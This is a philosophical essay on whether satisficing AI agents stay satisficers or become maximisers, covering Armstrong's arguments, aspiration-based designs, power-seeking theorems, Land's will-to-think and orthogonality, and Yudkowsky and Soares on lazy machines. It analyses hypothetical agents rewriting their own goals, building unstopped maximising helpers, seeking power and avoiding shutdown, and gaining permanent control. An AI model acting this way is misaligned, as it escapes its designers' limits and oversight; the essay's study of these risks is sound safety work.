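In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong argued that it would. Satisficers had seemed a promising design for AI, since a machine built to make only nine paperclips has no need to turn the whole planet into paperclips. Armstrong's satisficer is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. If its utility is the number of paperclips and the level is 9, it can stop when it is 90% sure that it has made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9.

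His reasoning, with *U* for the satisficer's utility function, goes as follows.

1. A *U*-maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected *U*, and a satisficer sometimes makes a different one.
2. So a *U*-maximiser yields at least as much expected *U* as an otherwise identical satisficer.
3. If the satisficer has a strategy that reaches its level, it can also reach that level by turning itself into a maximiser, which can use the same strategy or a better one.
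4. If the strategy is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, the rewrite is the easier way.

Similarly, someone who only wants an acceptable tax return may find it easier to hire an obsessive accountant than to learn the tax rules.

Armstrong mentions that step 2 can fail if other agents penalise maximisers. One commenter thought a satisficer might do better by making modest demands, because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition. But a maximiser can also make modest demands if they work best. The satisficer has an advantage only if others can tell it apart from a maximiser. Gauthier's constrained agents depended on the same kind of recognition.

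Step 4 is weaker than it looks, because a machine that cares only about paperclips has no reason to prefer an easier way of making them. Ease does matter if the machine takes the first good enough option it finds, as Simon's house seller did, because it may well find simple options first.

Even with that addition, the argument shows only that becoming a maximiser would be good enough. Another commenter pointed out that staying a satisficer might be good enough too. Armstrong replied that staying a satisficer might not reach the required level, whereas becoming a maximiser would.

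### Sally on the game show

A commenter called BruceyB invented a case of this kind. Sally the Satisficer is a contestant on a game show and needs an expected 9 paperclips. If she loses the opening coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, he offers her 10.

Sally knows that she will accept the 9, because 9 is good enough. Before the toss she therefore expects

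½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

which is below her target. A maximiser would turn down the 9 and take the 10, so it would expect

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

Sally can reach her target by becoming a maximiser but not by staying as she is, so she rewrites herself.

The example works only for a narrow range of targets. If Sally needed 8.5 or less, she could stay as she was. If she needed more than 9, she would turn down the 9 anyway, but she still couldn't reach her target, because nobody can expect more than 9 before the toss.

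Becoming a maximiser is also a bigger change than she needs. She could raise her threshold from 9 to 10 for any offers after the toss. She would then refuse the 9, take the 10 and do as well as a maximiser. So the example shows that a satisficer sometimes has a reason to change itself, but not that it has to change into a maximiser.

Sally may not need to rewrite herself. Several commenters noted that the problem arises because she judges one choice at a time. If she judged whole plans before the toss and stuck to the one she chose, much like McClennen's resolute agent, she could plan to refuse the 9 and remain a satisficer. Armstrong accepted this, but concluded that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximiser in many situations. Sally would do so on the game show, because her target equals the most that anyone can expect. With a target of 8.5, she could either accept or refuse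 the 9, since both would be good enough. Armstrong added that a satisficer with limited thinking power might still rewrite itself as a precaution, if it wasn't sure it could work out all the right plans in advance.

### What does the threshold apply to?

Armstrong's satisficer has a threshold for the *expected* number of paperclips. A commenter pointed out that it would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the expected number is 10. Most people wouldn't call that "good enough", because the satisficer would almost certainly get no paperclips at all.

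The commenter proposed capping the number of paperclips that count before taking the average. The table compares the two measures.

| Option | Expected paperclips | Expected paperclips if only the first 9 count |
|---|---|---|
| 9 for certain | 9 | 9 |
| 20 for certain | 20 | 9 |
| 90% chance of 10, otherwise none | 9 | 8.1 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹, otherwise none | 10 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

All four options are good enough for Armstrong's satisficer. A machine with the cap would accept only the first two if they were available. It would also have a reason not to turn itself into an ordinary paperclip maximiser, which would choose the hopeless gamble over a guaranteed 9.

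Armstrong rightly answers that the capped machine is already a maximiser, with an upper limit on its utility function. This affects how the machine behaves, because it keeps working even when it has almost certainly reached the limit. If it is 99.9% sure that it has nine paperclips, and would otherwise have none, its expected utility is 8.991. It can raise this slightly by counting them again, and then by building a better device for counting them. Armstrong's own satisficer would have stopped long before this point.

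The commenter who argued with him longest eventually agreed that satisficers either are maximisers or quickly become them, whichever definition one uses. That concession seems premature, because although the claim is true of the capped machine by definition, Armstrong's satisficer usually has acceptable options other than becoming a maximiser.

### Permission and preference

In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively *consistent* if it would approve of building another agent like itself, and reflectively *stable* if it would build only agents like itself. He says a satisficer is consistent but not stable. It will approve a satisficer as its successor, but it may also approve a maximiser, since it expects the maximiser's results to be good enough. A paperclip maximiser is stable in its goal, because an agent that wanted anything else would make fewer paperclips.

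*Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* claims that satisficers are not even consistent, because in some situations they will prefer to become maximisers. Yudkowsky's description is right when another satisficer would reach the target, but the paper's fits Sally, who will not approve a copy of herself because the copy would accept the 9.

In *Agents that don’t become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong explained the asymmetry with a step function. Let *g* be 0 for any expected utility below the threshold and 1 for any at or above it. A maximiser chooses policy *p* over policy *q* if

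E(*U*|*p*) > E(*U*|*q*).

Since *g* never goes down as expected utility goes up, it follows that

*g*(E(*U*|*p*)) ≥ *g*(E(*U*|*q*)).

A satisficer is therefore always allowed to choose what a maximiser would choose, but the threshold condition ("≥") doesn't require it to. If two policies both meet the threshold, they tie, and the choice between them has to depend on something else.

Exact ties are rare for a maximiser, but a satisficer faces them constantly. By March 2015, when he began a series of posts about satisficers on the forum LessWrong, Armstrong thought these ties were the real problem. He argued that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined because we imagine it doing the minimum required but never say what "minimum" means. Suppose it needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can press a button that makes one paperclip. It could meet that target by pressing the button and stopping, by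 turning itself into a maximiser that presses the button, or by sending out a machine to convert the universe into cream cheese and *then* pressing the button.

The rule for breaking ties therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a satisficer picks at random among good enough options and, at each decision, has a 1% chance of picking one that turns it into a maximiser. The chance that it is still a satisficer after 100 decisions is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 500 decisions it is less than 1%. A maximiser will rarely see any advantage in turning back. So even if satisficing only permits an agent to become a maximiser, that can be enough to make the stability claim true over a long enough time.

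A designer could add the rule "leave your own code alone whenever that is good enough". A satisficer with this rule would stay a satisficer except in cases like Sally's, and having it judge whole plans would deal with many of those. The rule expresses a preference about how the machine reaches its target, much like one of Piper's meta-ends, and it has to be designed in because the threshold doesn't supply it.

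Another possible remedy is to require the machine never to let its expected utility fall below the threshold in future, in the hope that it would then avoid risky changes. Armstrong said he had tried to design a satisficer of this kind and couldn't get it to work. Once the machine reached the threshold, it would blind itself or switch itself off, because an agent that learns nothing new never has to lower its estimates.

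### Building a maximiser instead

A rule that protects a satisficer's own code doesn't stop it from building another agent. One commenter thought this was the actual problem in the area, since a simple way to get enough of something is often to build a helper that gathers as much of it as possible. The satisficer stays unchanged, but the helper may keep gathering after the satisficer has enough.

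Suppose a satisficer that needs nine paperclips sets up an automatic factory to make them. Once it has all nine, a minute later, it has no reason to keep the factory running, but no reason to switch it off either, since extra paperclips make its plan neither better nor worse. The factory may keep running unless the satisficer thought to include switching it off in the plan.

The helper could do enormous damage without being a maximiser. Another commenter suggested a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself without optimising anything. Banning maximisers would therefore not prevent all the harms people feared from them. Armstrong granted that a rule against becoming or releasing "a maximiser or something similar" is very tricky to write.

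This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that satisficing will make a machine safe. It gives less support to the stability claim, because a satisficer that builds a maximiser hasn't become one. It supports the claim's other possibility, that an optimiser will replace the satisficer, only if the maximiser it builds takes over.

### Agents that can have too much

Armstrong's argument assumes that having more than enough is at least as good as having enough. A commenter suggested a machine whose utility is 1 if its expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. A paperclip maximiser would probably make far more than 11, so this machine has a reason not to become one.

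*Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* calls an agent like this a "doubly bounded satisficer", meaning that it tries to keep its expected utility between a lower bound *q* and an upper bound *r*. In the post's example, the agent will see two numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and its utility will be whichever number it picks. Tossing a coin gives it ½ on average, and always picking the higher number gives it ⅔. If its bounds are just either side of ½, it can toss a coin. If they are just either side of ⅔, the upper bound has no effect, because ⅔ is the most the agent can expect, and the lower bound forces it to act almost exactly like a maximiser.

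For bounds in between, the agent could pick the higher number when both are above ½ and toss a coin the rest of the time. The post calculates the average as 19/48, but this seems to be a slip. The higher of two numbers above ½ averages 5/6, so the correct figure is

¼ × 5/6 + ½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ = 25/48.

The post says that this policy doesn't correspond to maximising any natural utility function. The agent is indifferent between 0.3 and 0.6, and between 0.3 and 0.8, but it picks 0.8 over 0.6. No single ranking of the numbers can produce that pattern, just as none could for the bather who didn't notice small differences in temperature.

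An agent with an upper bound may still change into a different kind of agent. Armstrong's 2017 post describes a machine that wants its expected utility to be between 4 and 6. It has three actions, worth 0, 4 and 11, but one of them, selected at random, will become unavailable before it chooses. If it waits and loses the 11, it cannot raise its expected utility above 4. It can avoid depending on luck by committing now to choose 0 over 4, 4 over 11, and 11 over 0. Each pair is equally likely, so it expects (0 + 4 + 11)/3 = 5.

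These preferences run in a circle, so the machine has turned itself into an agent that doesn't maximise any utility function over the three actions. Any fixed ranking of the actions would miss the target. Always choosing the larger number would give it (4 + 11 + 11)/3, or about 8.7, and always choosing the smaller would give it about 1.3. Armstrong called the design "highly unstable" for this reason. It is a counterexample to the claim that every self-modifying agent becomes a maximiser, although the agent still rewrites itself.

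The design also has a more practical fault. Suppose the machine wants an expected number of paperclips between 8 and 11, and turning itself into a maximiser would produce 100. It can take a 10% chance of becoming a maximiser and a 90% chance of making nothing, because the expected number is then 10. Armstrong conceded that such a design can mix a maximising policy with deliberate inefficiency and so isn't really any safer than a satisficer. A commenter suggested also limiting the variance of the results, which would rule out this lottery because it produces either 0 or 100 paperclips.

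### Carrying a target forward

Some researchers have tried to design agents that aim for a target without going to extremes. SatisfIA's *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes an agent that tries to make the expected total of some quantity *equal* to a set value. It contrasts this with satisficing, which would still allow the agent to maximise. But it notes that an exact target doesn't rule out extreme actions. An agent told to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level could randomise between causing an ice age and causing runaway warming, with probabilities that made the expected temperature match the target. SatisfIA's agent therefore looks for intermediate actions.

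Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend the idea to several quantities at once. A shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most a euro each. At every step, the agent works out which expected totals it can still reach. It chooses an action and then sets a new target for the remaining steps, so that on average the new targets satisfy the old one. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent will meet its original target if its method can reach that target and its model of the world is correct. There are usually many policies that meet the target, so a designer can add rules that favour cautious ones.

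Sally wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she worked like this. Before the toss, her target is an expected 9 paperclips. If she loses she will get 8, so her target after winning must be 10, because ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. If she wins and the host then offers her 9 paperclips, she refuses because 9 is below her new target.

However, this doesn't prove that such an agent would stay the same if it could edit its own code. SatisfIA leaves agents that are part of their environment for later work. It treats the agent as entirely separate from its environment, so changing the agent isn't an available action. It also assumes that the designers write the decision procedure directly into the machine rather than letting it emerge from training. The agent has no reason like Sally's to change itself, but a change that led to the same expected total would still be acceptable to it.

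The table gives the position for each design, assuming that the agent understands its options and can edit itself.

| Design | Will it become a paperclip maximiser? |
|---|---|
| Threshold for expected paperclips, one choice at a time | It may at any time, and in cases like Sally's it has a reason to change somehow |
| The same threshold, applied to whole plans | It may, but doesn't need to if it can plan well enough |
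| The same threshold, with a rule to leave its code alone if that is good enough | Only in cases like Sally's, though it may build a maximiser |
| Only the first nine paperclips count | No, but it already maximises the capped number |
| Expected paperclips within a range | Not for certain if a maximiser would exceed the range, but it may gamble on it or become something else |
| Target carried forward at each step | It has no reason to, but nobody seems to have proved that it won't |

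Recent formal work mostly deals with neighbouring questions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) assumes that its agents maximise expected utility, so its results don't cover satisficers. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies whether an agent can verify a proposed change to itself. Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science, implies that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will behave in a given way. The second paper considers a similar difficulty about the relation between an agent and its modified version. It argues that better measures of success can't remove the difficulty, but that considering a finite list of proposals and limiting how they are evaluated can. This suggests that a satisficer that wants to remain one should choose only from a short list of changes it can check.

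### A satisficer can stay one and still seek power

People wanted satisficers to be stable mainly because they expected them to be less dangerous than maximisers. Alex Turner argued in 2021 that satisficers also tend to seek power, in the sense of keeping many options open. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) generalised the argument to a wide range of decision procedures, from optimal to random. They call many of these procedures "retargetable", which roughly means that changing the agent's goal can redirect it from one outcome to another.

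For example, suppose a robot can stay in its room or go through a door and finish in either of two others. The three rooms are worth 10, 5 and 0 to it in some order, and it picks at random among those that are good enough. If its threshold is 8, only one room is good enough, and that room is behind the door in four of the six possible orders. If its threshold is 4, two rooms are good enough. In two of the orders both are behind the door, so it always goes through. In the other four only one is, so it goes through half the time. Averaged over the six orders, the chance of going through the door is ⅔ at either threshold, and it is also ⅔ if all three rooms are good enough. If the door led to a thousand rooms, the average chance would be 1,000/1,001.

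The door stands for anything that gives the robot more possible outcomes, such as money or freedom from being switched off. But the calculation treats every ranking of the rooms as equally likely, and designers don't choose a robot's goals at random. If they rank the first room highest and set a high threshold, the robot stays where it is.

The result also depends on the robot choosing at random among the good enough rooms. Suppose it instead stays put whenever its own room is good enough. With a threshold of 8, it still goes through the door in four of the six orders, because its own room is usually not good enough. With a threshold of 4, it goes through in only two, and if every room is good enough, it never leaves.

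## Must an agent that understands its own intelligence make more of it its aim?

A satisficer that rewrites itself to reach its target never asks whether the target is worth reaching. The philosopher Nick Land thinks a sufficiently advanced mind would have to ask. It would know that its own thinking changes it, including what it wants, so it couldn't treat any fixed goal as beyond question. Land believes the only goal to survive would be the improvement of intelligence itself, which he calls the "will-to-think", though he doesn't claim that a mind with this goal would be kind to people. If he is right, an agent that fully understands itself can't remain either a satisficer content with nine paperclips or a paperclip maximiser.

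Part of Land's case is about where ends come from. In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro described "basic drives" that he expected almost all advanced AI systems to have, such as protecting themselves, acquiring resources and using them efficiently. Land goes further and claims, in a line Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes". He argues that final ends have only ever arisen in nature "through hypertrophy of an instrumental value". On this view, every final end is a means that has outgrown its original use. For example, a taste for sugar helped our ancestors find enough calories, and many people now want sugar even when they have far too many.

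Pollack finds this account of nature plausible, since love and loyalty may exist only because they helped our ancestors pass on their genes. But even if it is true, it doesn't support Land's conclusion. A father whose love for his daughter has an evolutionary explanation still wants her to be happy for her own sake. Land's premise is about how final ends begin, and it implies that means can turn into ends of many kinds. Pollack adds that if nothing outside nature sets our purposes, he may choose his own, and he would choose the health and happiness of human societies over the growth of intelligence.

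### Two pills for Gandhi

Land's main argument reworks a thought experiment about Gandhi, which Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives in its usual form. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he knows what it does and doesn't want anyone killed. A paperclip maximiser would protect its goal in the same way.

Land thinks this case is too easy, because Gandhi knows in advance how the pill will change him. In his version, the pill will make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but may also change his values in ways that only someone who has taken it could think through. Land asks whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing. He holds that any answer except "no" is "self-destructively contradictory", because we can't consider the question without relying on thought. He adds that if some people refuse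 to think, the practical question is who will win.

Gandhi can refuse this pill without contradicting himself. Suppose he expects to prevent 100 murders as he is. With the pill he would prevent 1,000 if his values survived, but cause 500 if they didn't. If *p* is the chance that they survive, he should take the pill only if

1,000*p* − 500(1 − *p*) > 100,

which means that *p* must be above 0.4. He uses his intelligence to decide, and depending on *p* it may tell him to stay less intelligent than he could be.

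Land could object that Gandhi has no way of knowing *p*. Gandhi can't work out what he would come to value, but he might learn something from other people who had taken the pill, or from taking a very small dose. He could also look for a safer way to become more intelligent, although Land presents the choice as yes or no. If Gandhi had no idea what the pill would do to his values, his ignorance would hardly be a reason to take it.

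Gandhi has to think in order to decide about the pill, but this commits him to very little, just as doing sums to decide whether he can afford a maths course doesn't commit a man to enrolling. Gandhi can trust intelligence as a guide without wanting more of it for its own sake. Land moves from the first to the second when he writes that whatever we consistently want leads through a superior intelligence, which he names Pythia after the oracle at Delphi, and that "what we really want, is Pythia". Even if we needed Pythia to get anything we want, we might not want it for its own sake.

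Land's pill does resemble ordinary reflection. Most people don't know exactly what they value, and they find out partly by thinking. A student who takes an ethics course may unexpectedly become a vegetarian. Avoiding all such courses to protect one's present opinions would be foolish, so Land is right that people shouldn't treat every value they now hold as beyond question. But the student may be taking the course because she wants to live well and isn't sure how, and she might conclude that living well means spending less time on courses.

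### Can any level of intelligence go with any end?

Land opposes the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defines it as the claim that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. He pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible agent at almost every point. For example, an agent might be brilliant and want only to calculate the digits of π.

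Bostrom uses "intelligence" in roughly the sense of step 1, as skill in finding means to ends. To show that this is compatible with very strange ends, he borrows a character from Parfit who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. Perhaps that makes him irrational, but he could still be very good at planning. As Arbital points out, reserving the word "intelligent" for agents with sensible goals wouldn't make a paperclip maximiser any less capable.

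Bostrom allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system, for example, may not have enough memory for complicated goals. Like Armstrong, he also doubts that a mind that wanted to be stupid would stay intelligent. He compares the thesis to David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate action, but he doesn't think the thesis depends on that view. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them.

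Arbital distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is only that, for any achievable goal, there could be an agent that pursues it. In the strong form, such an agent also needn't be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself, because pursuing a goal is no harder than working out how to achieve it.

Arbital illustrates the strong form with aliens who pay us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make more, and we would remember to eat, study metallurgy and guard the factory. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake could do all this at least as well as we could. The aliens couldn't pay us to make the number of apples on a table both odd and even, but that is because the goal is impossible, not because an agent couldn't want it.

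The strong form could be false. Arbital says it would fail if agents with some goals had special difficulty ensuring that they kept pursuing them, which is roughly the failure Land predicts. As evidence against such a failure, Arbital cites mathematical descriptions of agents that approve of successors with the same goal, whichever goal the designer chose. By early 2017, this work covered agents that can reflect on themselves and are uncertain about logical facts. The descriptions required an impractical amount of computing, but the researchers had found no sign that more practical versions would work for only some goals.

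Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was less sure. Arbital reports that he gave significant probability to the idea that only certain goals can remain stable in powerful agents with limited computing. For example, an agent that retrains parts of itself might only be able to check goals about its own sensory data. In the comments, he objected to other people's 99% confidence in the thesis, but he thought human values were a much more likely exception than paperclips. So even if the strong form is false, it doesn't follow that powerful agents would end up with intelligence as their goal.

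### What does self-knowledge add?

An agent that studies itself may discover that its goal is an accident. A paperclip maximiser, for example, might learn that it wants paperclips only because an engineer needed a simple test task. Land expects a truly intelligent machine would then outgrow the goal. Whether it would depends on what the machine could do with this information.

A sceptic might object that if the arguments for orthogonality show that a brilliant mind could want only paperclips, perhaps they also show that a brilliant mind could believe that the sky is green. Such a mind would refuse to change this belief because it would think the new belief was false. The reply on Arbital is that a mind that understands how its camera works will want its beliefs to depend on what the camera detects, so it can discover that the sky is blue. But no sensor reading gives a paperclip maximiser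 a similar reason to stop wanting paperclips, because it would not expect stopping to lead to more of them.

Learning where a belief came from can also undermine it, as when you discover that you believe a bridge is safe only because of a misprint. The origin matters because you wanted your belief to match the facts about the bridge. If the machine wanted its goals to match what its engineer intended, or what it would want after long reflection, then learning about the test task could give it reason to change them. But wanting that match would be a further goal, which the machine may or may not already have.

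Bostrom describes a standard way to measure how useful information is. It is the expected value of the agent's best decision with the information, minus the expected value of its best decision without it. In simple models the difference is never negative, but it is zero if the information wouldn't change any decision. The paperclip maximiser may therefore gain a great deal from learning how fast its processor runs and nothing from learning about the engineer's test task.

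Bostrom describes several circumstances in which self-knowledge can still change an agent's final ends. An agent may benefit from deleting a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision. It may also want to become the kind of agent that has certain values, such as compassion. People who decide to have a child often foresee that they will come to love it for its own sake, even if they don't much like children now. In each case the agent has a reason to change its ends, but not a reason to adopt intelligence in particular as an end.

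A harder problem arises when an agent learns that its picture of the world is wrong. Suppose a machine wants to maximise the number of souls in heaven and then concludes that there are no souls. It can't carry on as before. Bostrom mentions that an agent may have to translate its old goal into its new picture of the world, and in this case there may be no obviously correct translation. This is the best support for the view that intelligence and goals are not fully independent. But it shows only that learning can unsettle a goal, not what will replace it. Even the goal of becoming more intelligent might need translating if the machine discovers that it had misunderstood what intelligence is.

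### From useful to wanted

Agents with very different final ends are likely to share some instrumental ones, a familiar point that falls between Land's view and complete independence. Bostrom, building on Omohundro's work, calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. Certain things make success more likely for most goals, so he infers that many agents will pursue them. His examples include survival, resources, greater intelligence, better technology and keeping one's final goals unchanged.

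Efficiency falls under better technology, which at its simplest means finding better ways to turn given inputs into valued outputs. Bostrom says this depends on whose values we have in mind. Mechanical looms made cloth with far less labour, but handloom weavers had good reason to oppose them, because the looms made their skills worthless. An agent may also decide that a better tool isn't worth learning to use.

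The case for greater intelligence has similar limits. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for its own intelligence. One that never bets has little to lose from slightly inconsistent beliefs, so it may not bother to correct them. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain. He expects intelligence to be most valuable to an agent that has nearly unlimited goals and might become the first superintelligence, because it could then shape the whole future.

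None of this makes intelligence a final end, and the difference can show in how an agent behaves. Suppose a machine has ten days to make paperclips. It can make 100 a day, and each day that it spends improving itself adds 50 to its output on every later day. If it improves itself for the first *d* days, it will make

(10 − *d*)(100 + 50*d*)

paperclips. That is 1,000 if it never improves itself and 1,800 if it does so for four days, which is the best it can do. On the fifth day it should start making paperclips. A machine that wanted only to become more intelligent would go on improving itself for all ten days and make none.

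With 1,000 days available, the first machine should improve itself for 499 days. The two machines would look the same during that time, so an observer who saw either one improving itself would learn very little about its final end. This may be one reason Land's view is tempting. If the most capable agents spend most of their time becoming more capable, it is easy to think that this must be what they want.

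People sometimes come to value a means as an end. A miser may start by saving for his old age and end up loving money for its own sake. But a machine that aimed to make paperclips and understood itself would be better placed than the miser to notice such a change. It would also have a reason to prevent it, since it would make fewer paperclips if self-improvement became its goal. Self-knowledge therefore counts against Land's prediction on this point.

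Even if something would help an agent achieve its goals, the agent won't necessarily pursue it. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) separates two claims that he finds in Bostrom's thesis. Goal Realization is the claim that some things would increase the chances of achieving a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

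Thorstad criticizes the argument that AI systems will seek power over humanity. That argument needs a still stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that many agents would pursue such things far enough to disempower humanity permanently. But his distinction applies equally to intelligence. A novelist might write better books if she took a drug that sharpened her mind, but refuse it because it would make her impatient with her children.

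A defender of instrumental convergence can reply that robbing the bank would help with some of Thorstad's goals but badly damage others, so it isn't useful to him overall. This is a fair reply, but it means that we can't predict what an agent will pursue just from its usefulness for most goals. We also need to know what else the agent cares about, and Thorstad complains that the mathematical results assume almost nothing about the agent's designers. He cites work by Dmitri Gallow which suggests that, with so few assumptions, Goal Pursuit holds for only a few things, such as keeping options open and preserving one's current goals. Land expects the opposite of the second.

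Thorstad shares one of Land's suspicions. He describes a "wise fool problem" in arguments that treat an agent as wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to recognise and respond to the reasons against doing so. Land finds a brilliant mind devoted to paperclips absurd for a similar reason. But Thorstad concludes only that people who predict such agents must argue, rather than assume, that moral reasons wouldn't move those agents. He doesn't claim that wisdom would give every agent the same final goal.

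### Which agents would survive?

Land's question about who will win suggests another argument, which doesn't require self-knowledge to change an agent's aims. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post from April 2026, develops it in detail. The post accepts that a genius paperclip maximiser is logically possible, but denies that training, self-modification and competition are likely to produce one. It predicts that agents whose goals lead them directly towards more intelligence will have a Darwinian advantage.

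The post's main reason is that a simple goal is a burden. A paperclip is a rough human category, so an agent that comes to see the world in terms of some future physics has to keep working out what counts as one. It also has to defend the goal against changes that would make it more adaptable. The post argues that an agent with these burdens may lose to rivals that aim directly at becoming more capable.

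However, the agent could put off much of this work until it was ready to make paperclips. Even if it had to do some of it continuously, the work might take up a negligible share of its resources. Suppose the agent has 100 computers and uses one of them to keep track of what a paperclip is. After its stock has doubled ten times, it has 102,400, and if the task hasn't become harder, it still needs only one. According to the post, the task will become harder as the agent's understanding changes. That is possible, but its rivals would then face a similar problem. If intelligence is skill in achieving ends, an agent that wants more of it must decide which ends the skill should be for, since the best upgrade for playing chess may not be the best one for diplomacy. Keeping those ends clear seems at least as hard as keeping clear what a paperclip is.

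A more basic difficulty is that competition acts on what agents do. Arbital argues that a paperclip maximiser doesn't need to enjoy science to do it well, because it can see as clearly as we can that science leads to more paperclips. If it does the same research and builds the same defences as a rival that loves intelligence for its own sake, competition can't favour either. The post grants that curiosity can affect behaviour without being a final end, but replies that this doesn't settle which kind of agent lasts longer under pressure. That is correct, but the post needs evidence that the two would behave differently and that the difference would favour the lover of intelligence. In the ten-day example, they act differently only once the paperclip maximiser has improved itself enough and turns to making paperclips.

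The post cites humans as evidence that intelligence makes narrow goals more general. Natural selection shaped us to leave descendants, yet we use contraception and build monasteries, and some of us ruin our lives through an obsession with chess. This is good evidence that goals can drift in creatures that never evolved a way to protect them. But people's goals have drifted in many directions, and few people have made becoming more intelligent the purpose of their lives.

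The argument also doesn't always attack the same thesis. The orthogonality thesis is mostly about which agents are possible, and Bostrom says it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy in practice. If keeping a simple goal made an agent less efficient, that would count against Arbital's strong form. But if paperclip maximisers are merely rare because they lose to other agents, both forms could still be true. One commenter thought the post had shown only that there won't be arbitrarily powerful intelligences with arbitrarily dull goals, and that this had no implications for making AI safe.

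Another commenter doubted that competition favours intelligence at all. Ants do very well because they are closely adapted to their surroundings, even though evolution improves them slowly. Small programs could copy themselves using almost no resources and adopt useful tricks from their competitors, so huge numbers of fairly simple agents might defeat a few very clever ones. The post's author replied that ants aren't competing with us to control the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. That may be true of ants, but the commenter's programs would adapt much faster. Brains also use energy, and an agent that uses more energy on thinking than the thinking is worth in its surroundings will lose to one that uses less. The sea squirt does well partly because it stops maintaining a brain it no longer needs.

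Selection also requires rivals. An agent with a simple goal might gain complete control before anything could compete with it. The post calls this possibility "the real crux", but argues that permanent control would be extremely demanding because the agent would have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully foresee. This is a good reason to expect the agent to stay intelligent, but it would need its intelligence to protect its goal. Once it judged that the next improvement would use up more paperclips than it saved, it could leave its mind as it was and make paperclips.

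## Does the argument limit what future AI can be?

A paperclip maximiser that stops improving its mind still makes as many paperclips as it can. Many people would prefer a machine that did its job well enough and then stopped. If the argument about inefficiency were sound, nobody could build a highly intelligent machine that did this. But even if the argument fails, such a machine might be very hard to build, or so unprofitable that no firm would try.

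### The case against lazy machines

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the strongest reasons for doubt in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that laziness is attractive, since a lazy machine won't put much effort into outwitting its programmers or gaining power. But they think it would be very hard to make a machine that is both extremely clever and reliably lazy. Some of their reasons are arguments and others are predictions.

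One argument is that a lazy agent may build a hard-working one. Someone who hates work would gladly build a tireless servant to do everything for him. Even someone who doesn't mind work, and simply stops when the job is done, might find it about as easy to build the servant as to do the job. This resembles Armstrong's argument that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser. The strength of the lazy-agent argument depends on the job. Building a robot is more work than fetching one cup of coffee, but if the job is to cure cancer, the easiest way may well be to build a better researcher first, and people want very clever machines for jobs like that.

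The argument also assumes that the agent minds only its own effort. A machine that equally disliked effort by anything it had built would have no reason to build the servant. But it is hard to define which effort such a machine should count, since almost anything it does will cause somebody to do some work.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that lazy people aren't necessarily easy to satisfy. They describe asking people who claim to have no vast ambitions whether they would consider wiping out malaria if a friendly genie reliably granted what they really want and warned them about side effects. Someone who says yes was unambitious only because large changes normally take a lot of work. A more capable agent can do more with the same effort, so a limit on its effort doesn't limit its effects.

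This is a good objection to laziness but a weaker one to modesty, because an agent that wanted very little would have little to ask the genie for. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the reply that an agent with one satisfied preference and one unsatisfied preference is still unsatisfied. A machine with nine modest wants and one boundless want will keep working because of the boundless one. A designer would therefore have to make sure every want was modest, which is hard when nobody can read a list of the machine's wants.

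Yudkowsky and Soares's claims about training are predictions. They accept that gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its results, could produce a language model that talks like a lazy person and turns down some invitations to build dangerous servants. They predict that the laziness wouldn't last in a system that could also develop miracle cures. They imagine a huge international project that penalises an AI for doing more than each problem needs, and expect it to produce "something like a surface patch", which would fail as the machine reflected on and changed itself.

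They base this mainly on the claim that "push on reality in this direction" is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than "push a little, but not too much, and don't build anything that pushes harder". They call this a recurring lesson of research on the problem, and their stories about lazy people simplifications of it. But they support the claim with a general impression of that research rather than a particular theorem or experiment, so a reader who doesn't share the impression has little reason to accept it.

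A rule for stopping at a target can be simple. A thermostat heats a room to 20°C and then switches off the heating, and its rule is hardly longer than "heat the room". The rule gets complicated when it also has to forbid building other machines and trying too hard to get exactly the right temperature. A thermostat doesn't need those extra clauses because it isn't capable of either. So the claim about simplicity is more plausible for very capable machines, although nobody has yet been able to test it on them.

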